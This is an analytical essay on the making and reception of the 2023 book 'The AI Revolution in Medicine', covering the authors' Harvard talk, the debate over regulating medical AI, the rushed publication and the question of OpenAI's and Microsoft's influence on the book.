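The Harvard talk took place on the day news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was leaving Google. Someone in the online audience asked about the view that AI will end the world, and Goldberg passed the question to Lee. He said the danger was a technology that might become extremely powerful and available to everyone on the planet. Nobody knew whether such a world would be safe, he said, so he favoured OpenAI's policy of approaching it gradually. Goldberg replied "Sleep easy" when he said he was certain that GPT-4 itself would not cause human extinction.

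But when Kohane asked Goldberg for her own view, she said she wanted international governmental bodies to take on the problem "yesterday". The best suggestion she had heard was Sam Altman's, for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which she described as regulating nuclear power. National authorities actually license and regulate reactors, while the IAEA sets safety standards and inspects nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. She called Altman's idea a "no brainer" and did not mention that he headed a company such an agency would cover.

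Kohane said he saw no catastrophe in using GPT-4 in medicine under the right controls. He was more worried that people would use fear of catastrophe as a cover for protecting their income. American doctors and hospitals often earn more when they do more to a patient, so an AI that recommends fewer procedures threatens their income. He may be right about the motive, but the fear may still be well founded. By 2025 he expected that hospitals, instead of opposing AI systems, would adjust them to favour profitable scans and billing codes.

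Goldberg still wanted rules in 2025, this time for medicine. She said the United States had no standing regulation of medical AI at all. This is an exaggeration, since the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI software sold as a medical device, but it is close to the truth for a general chatbot that a doctor consults on a phone. She argued that rules could help the industry, as she believed they had in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where biotech companies flourished after the city told them how to dispose of laboratory waste. Kohane agreed that rules could remove uncertainty about liability. He wanted specialists such as surgeons to say what the rules should require, but had seen no sign of this. Goldberg conceded that a rule that made sense today might not in six months.

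She had less sympathy for hospitals. It drove her "kind of crazy" that individual doctors used AI because they knew it would improve care while their institutions failed to set new norms. She said hospitals had a "moral imperative" to use tools that improve care. She later added that she knew of no indication yet that AI was shortening patients' treatment or making doctors more efficient. Care can improve without becoming faster, but a hospital would want evidence of one or the other. Kohane noted that hospitals run on thin margins and have to make a new tool work across many departments. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), experts writing on AI in medicine found that hospitals and developers had little motivation to conduct or share rigorous evaluations. If so, hospitals will not get the evidence they need just by being bolder. The experts suggested federal incentives.

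Goldberg's most provocative view was that informed consent about AI was unnecessary. "Who cares about informed consent about AI," she said. "Don't want it. Don't need it." The bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky had asked on the podcast why people insisted on telling patients about every AI tool, and letting them refuse it, when the rate of human error in medicine was awful.

She has a point about forms, since patients already sign papers they do not read, and another signature would not help them judge a model. But Kohane's growth hormone case gives patients a good reason to care. GPT-4 reversed its advice when he told it to act as an insurer's employee instead of a specialist, and a parent who saw only the recommendation could not know which instructions had produced it. Human doctors have conflicts of interest too. Kohane told a story about his own dentist, who proposed an expensive procedure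 a few weeks before worrying aloud about paying for repairs to a yacht, but Kohane at least knew who was advising him and how the man was paid.

Disclosure could give patients similar information about an AI without asking them to approve every tool. Kohane proposed a record called MedLog, which would store the exact version of the AI, the data it had and the context of each decision, so investigators could work out what went wrong, as they do with an aircraft's black box. Goldberg thought this sounded great. MedLog would help after a patient was harmed or when a pattern of bad advice appeared, but a patient deciding whether to accept a treatment would still need someone to tell them that an AI had recommended it and whom the AI was working for.

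## OpenAI's and Microsoft's part, and publication in April 2023

The release of ChatGPT meant that Lee, Goldberg and Kohane had to finish their book quickly. ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months, according to Mesko's *The ChatGPT (Generative Artificial Intelligence) Revolution Has Made Artificial Intelligence Approachable* (2023). Doctors and patients were trying it without guidance, and a book published a year later would have reached them after their habits had formed.

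In the Countway Library transcript, Lee said Pearson "had to bend over backwards" to get the book out on time, and he credited Weishung Liu, who managed the project, with helping them do so.

They could write fast partly because Lee already had a lot of material. In a 2025 Microsoft Research episode with Bill Gates and Sébastien Bubeck, he recalled writing a report of a couple of hundred pages on the model's medical abilities soon after he got access. Few people knew about the model, so he sent copies to Gates and Bubeck. Many of the report's examples later went into the book, so a good part of its evidence came from work Lee did on assignment for Microsoft and OpenAI.

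### From the December rush to 14 April

The authors were still working on the text after December. Altman's foreword cites an article from 13 February 2023, and Lee's chapter on understanding cites a paper from 16 February. In the opening chapter, Lee writes that GPT-4 is already public and that companies are launching dozens of products with it. He must have revised that chapter after the release on 14 March or written it in anticipation.

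Pearson's cover file is time-stamped 20 March, six days after GPT-4's release, but the back-cover text still says that AI's next generation "is coming fast". Pearson changed this to "GPT-4 is now here" in its online description. It published the book on 14 April, four and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

Because the model was so new, Lee and colleagues called the book "a work in progress" and expected its conversations to go out of date within weeks. They also wrote in a hurry and had little time to check the text, which probably explains some of its errors. The notice at the foot of each page of the reviewers' copy also has a misprint, "For review purposed only".

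A more serious problem is that Altman's foreword supports its claims about GPT-4 with sources published while the model was secret, which are not evidence of what it could do. He lists four things that GPT-4 "can" do in medicine, with a footnote for each. The footnotes cite a *Forbes* article about ChatGPT, a 2021 paper about GPT-3, a June 2022 explainer called *What is GPT-4?* and a December 2022 blog post. He also writes that GPT-4 can answer medical questions "using reliable sources of information", but GeekWire reported that March that the chatbot on its own had no connection to the internet, so it could not look anything up. As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman surely had better evidence, so the most likely explanation is haste.

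Speed explains only part of what went wrong. Lee told Gates and Bubeck that the authors "just made a bunch of guesses" about healthcare because nobody had access to the model. With a few more months of secret work, they would have caught some false references and bad arithmetic, but they could not have learned how hospitals would behave once they had GPT-4.

### Other dates, and a shortage of copies

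Other sources give different publication dates. In April 2023 the blog Marginal Revolution gave the book's due date as 13 May, and Emory University's library lists it under 6 May. Microsoft's publication page gives May 2023, but the data behind the page give 22 April, and an earlier copy of the page gave October 2023. The O'Reilly online library dates the e-book to April.

Nobody has explained the differences. Pearson may have planned to publish in May and then brought the date forward, leaving the old date in some catalogues. October looks like a clerical error. The May dates cannot be right for the first printing, because David Shaywitz, moderating the Harvard talk at the start of May, said the book was already in its third printing. He also said the audiobook would be out at the end of May, but O'Reilly lists it with a December date.

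Shaywitz told the audience that Amazon was having trouble keeping the book in stock. Kohane joked that nobody had read it because nobody could get hold of it, though its notoriety had already led doctors to contact him about their own use of ChatGPT. The book went through three printings in less than three weeks, which suggests that Pearson had underestimated demand. We can't infer how many copies it sold, because the size of the print runs is not public and a publisher in a hurry may print in small batches.

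### What each company contributed

OpenAI provided access to GPT-4, and Altman wrote the foreword. He said he was "proud to support this book" and backed its call for urgent work to test, certify and monitor medical uses of the model. He also wrote that researchers, developers and regulators would ideally deal with the model's errors before medicine adopted it widely, but that healthcare workers would not wait. He was right that they wouldn't wait, but this was also a comfortable position for the head of the company releasing the model.

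Microsoft was more closely involved. It employed Lee, the lead author, and Bubeck. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had helped Altman choose the early testers. Goldberg also interviewed Scott and Karmel Allison, a Microsoft AI specialist, and Shaywitz (2023) quoted from these conversations in *New Book Contemplates How Generative AI Will Serve Man*. Smith (2023), in *Book Review*, wrote that the book closes with a piece by Scott. The table of contents lists no such piece, so Smith may have been thinking of Goldberg's interview with him.

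Lee's story that Microsoft's public relations staff hated the pairing with Harvard suggests that the book did not start as a publicity project. But the company promoted it once it was nearly finished. In March 2023, a Microsoft Research podcast featured Lee and advertised the "soon-to-be-released" book.

Bubeck's part is less clear. When Lee thanked him in 2025, he said only "Seb, you helped." Pearson put "with Sébastien Bubeck" on the cover, below the names of the three authors, but left him out of the copyright line. Microsoft's page and Texas A&M University's library catalogue list him as a fourth author.

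Before he saw GPT-4, Bubeck had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that language models of its type could never reason. He told Lee and Gates in a meeting that no such model could solve a certain problem. Gates, who had already seen OpenAI's new model, proposed giving it the problem, and it solved it on the spot. Bubeck was then the first researcher Lee brought into the secret project, and in March 2023 they and other colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on their early experiments with GPT-4. This background suggests that Bubeck would have been most useful on the chapters about understanding, mathematics and coding, but this is a guess, and Lee has spoken of those chapters as his own.

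Pearson printed an endorsement from Gates on the cover. Most of it is about AI in general, and only the last sentence mentions the book, which he calls an "early exploration of the opportunities and responsibilities of AI in medicine". Lee said Gates had also given the authors a review.

Gates co-founded Microsoft, had read Lee's secret report, and had set OpenAI a challenge, so he was not an outside judge. He had told OpenAI that he would be convinced if a model could score a 5 on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which probably explains why Brockman showed Lee biology questions. About six months after Gates set the challenge, OpenAI brought an early GPT-4 to dinner at his house, where it answered most of the questions well.

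### Did the companies control the book?

In a note at the front, Lee and colleagues state that neither Harvard Medical School, Microsoft nor OpenAI had "any editorial control over this book". At Harvard, Goldberg said the same about Microsoft, and Lee said it was "really very obvious". Shaywitz agreed that the book did not read like "corporate claptrap", apart from one or two slams at Google.

This has some merit. The authors printed false and foolish answers from a product that Microsoft was about to sell, and Lee admitted that he did not know how the model did what it did. Kohane wrote that nobody should use GPT-4 in medical settings without direct human supervision, and the prologue calls for testing "on the widest possible scale" as soon as possible. A company that wanted only praise would probably have softened at least some of this. Goldberg, who edited the text, also came from outside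 both companies.

But the errors are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. Only the mistakes that Lee, Goldberg and Kohane noticed and chose to print suggest independence. The ones they missed, such as the claim that Meg was not suicidal, show poor checking, which is just as likely in a book that a company controls. Reporting hallucinations in April 2023 also revealed no embarrassing secret. ChatGPT users had already seen them, and Pearson mentioned them on the cover to help sell the book.

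The call for testing also comes between two points that suited the companies. In the prologue, the authors hope to persuade readers that GPT-4 has "game-changing potential", that its risks mean wide testing must begin, and that work must start right away to give as many people as possible access to it. Shaywitz noticed that none of them seriously considered the pause in developing such models that Elon Musk and others had just proposed. The authors may have thought a pause was a bad idea, as did many people without a stake in Microsoft. Still, a book from inside the company was unlikely to include a case for one.

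Microsoft had an immediate commercial interest in medical uses of GPT-4. GeekWire reported in late March that Nuance, Microsoft's medical documentation subsidiary, was already building GPT-4 into a note-taking system and would preview it that summer. Lee said in the same article that easing paperwork was the use of GPT-4 he thought about most, which was a sensible choice but also the use Microsoft was preparing to sell.

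OpenAI and Microsoft could influence the book without editing it. Scott and Altman decided who saw the model, and Lee needed clearance from the top of Microsoft before he could phone Kohane. Lee, Goldberg and Kohane could not publish transcripts from a secret model, so OpenAI also decided how early the book could appear. If editorial control includes the power to block a book, OpenAI had that power in practice until 14 March, whatever the three had agreed with Pearson. Microsoft did not need to approve the manuscript for its views to be represented, because one of its vice presidents was the lead author.

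The statement is probably true in the sense the authors intended, that nobody at either company could order changes. Readers can't test it properly because the terms on which OpenAI and Microsoft gave access are not public. It is also not public whether either company could check the manuscript for confidential information, whether Lee wrote on Microsoft's time, or how the authors shared any advance and royalties. Goldberg's pay matters most, because her independence is good evidence for the statement if Pearson alone paid her, but much weaker evidence if Microsoft paid any part.

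Independent experts could have made up for some of this, but hardly any had access before the release. Even afterwards, OpenAI disclosed few details of how it had built and trained GPT-4. The company published a technical report on the model. *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues, 2024), a review of that report by outside academics, came out ten months after the release. Readers in April 2023 had to rely mostly on the word of Lee, Goldberg and Kohane and on what they could try themselves.

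### The reception

Early reviews were warm, and several came from people with ties to the authors. The blog Marginal Revolution recommended the book "especially for the skeptics" before it was published. The post repeated the authors' figure of more than 90 percent on the medical licensing exam and their statement about editorial control, without examining either.

In his review of 2 April, Shaywitz called the book "engaging and timely" and found Goldberg's perspective the most pragmatic of the three. He expressed real alarm only in a joke. The review's title refers to an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which aliens bring a book called *To Serve Man*, which turns out to be a cookbook, and he ended by wondering whether the technology might choose how to use us.

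He was also a lecturer in Kohane's department at Harvard. He had known Kohane for decades and had led a National Academy of Medicine project on Covid data with Lee. Shaywitz told the Harvard audience all this, and said he had never seen the two men react to anything as they did to GPT-4. He knew how they usually behaved, which makes that observation more informative, but his praise of the book should count for less because they were his friends.

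Lee's other publicity that spring also came through outlets connected to him or Kohane. Besides his employer's podcast, he appeared on 29 March in *The GPT-4 Episode* (2023), on the podcast of NEJM AI, a new journal whose editor-in-chief was Kohane.

Smith, who runs the health data company Health Data Movers, had no obvious tie to the authors. He reviewed the book in August for HIStalk, a health technology news site, and liked the variety that their different backgrounds brought. He had been a consultant on electronic records, and was glad to think that the typing he had helped impose on doctors might finally be useful. His main complaint was that the book was too cautious, and he wanted a more radical prediction, in which AI changes how people live so much that they get different illnesses and injuries. A reader commented below the review that the book had come out exactly one month after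 GPT-4, and asked how the authors had written it so fast.

In October 2023, the patient advocate Dave deBronkart called *The AI Revolution in Medicine* the "best book by far on AI in healthcare". He appeared on Lee's podcast about a year and a half later.

None of these reviews appeared in a medical journal or a newspaper. Neither Shaywitz nor Smith checked the book's medical cases or mentioned the mistakes the authors had missed, although by August anyone could have given GPT-4 the same prompts. Shaywitz did ask GPT-4 to write an opening paragraph in the style of *The New Yorker*.
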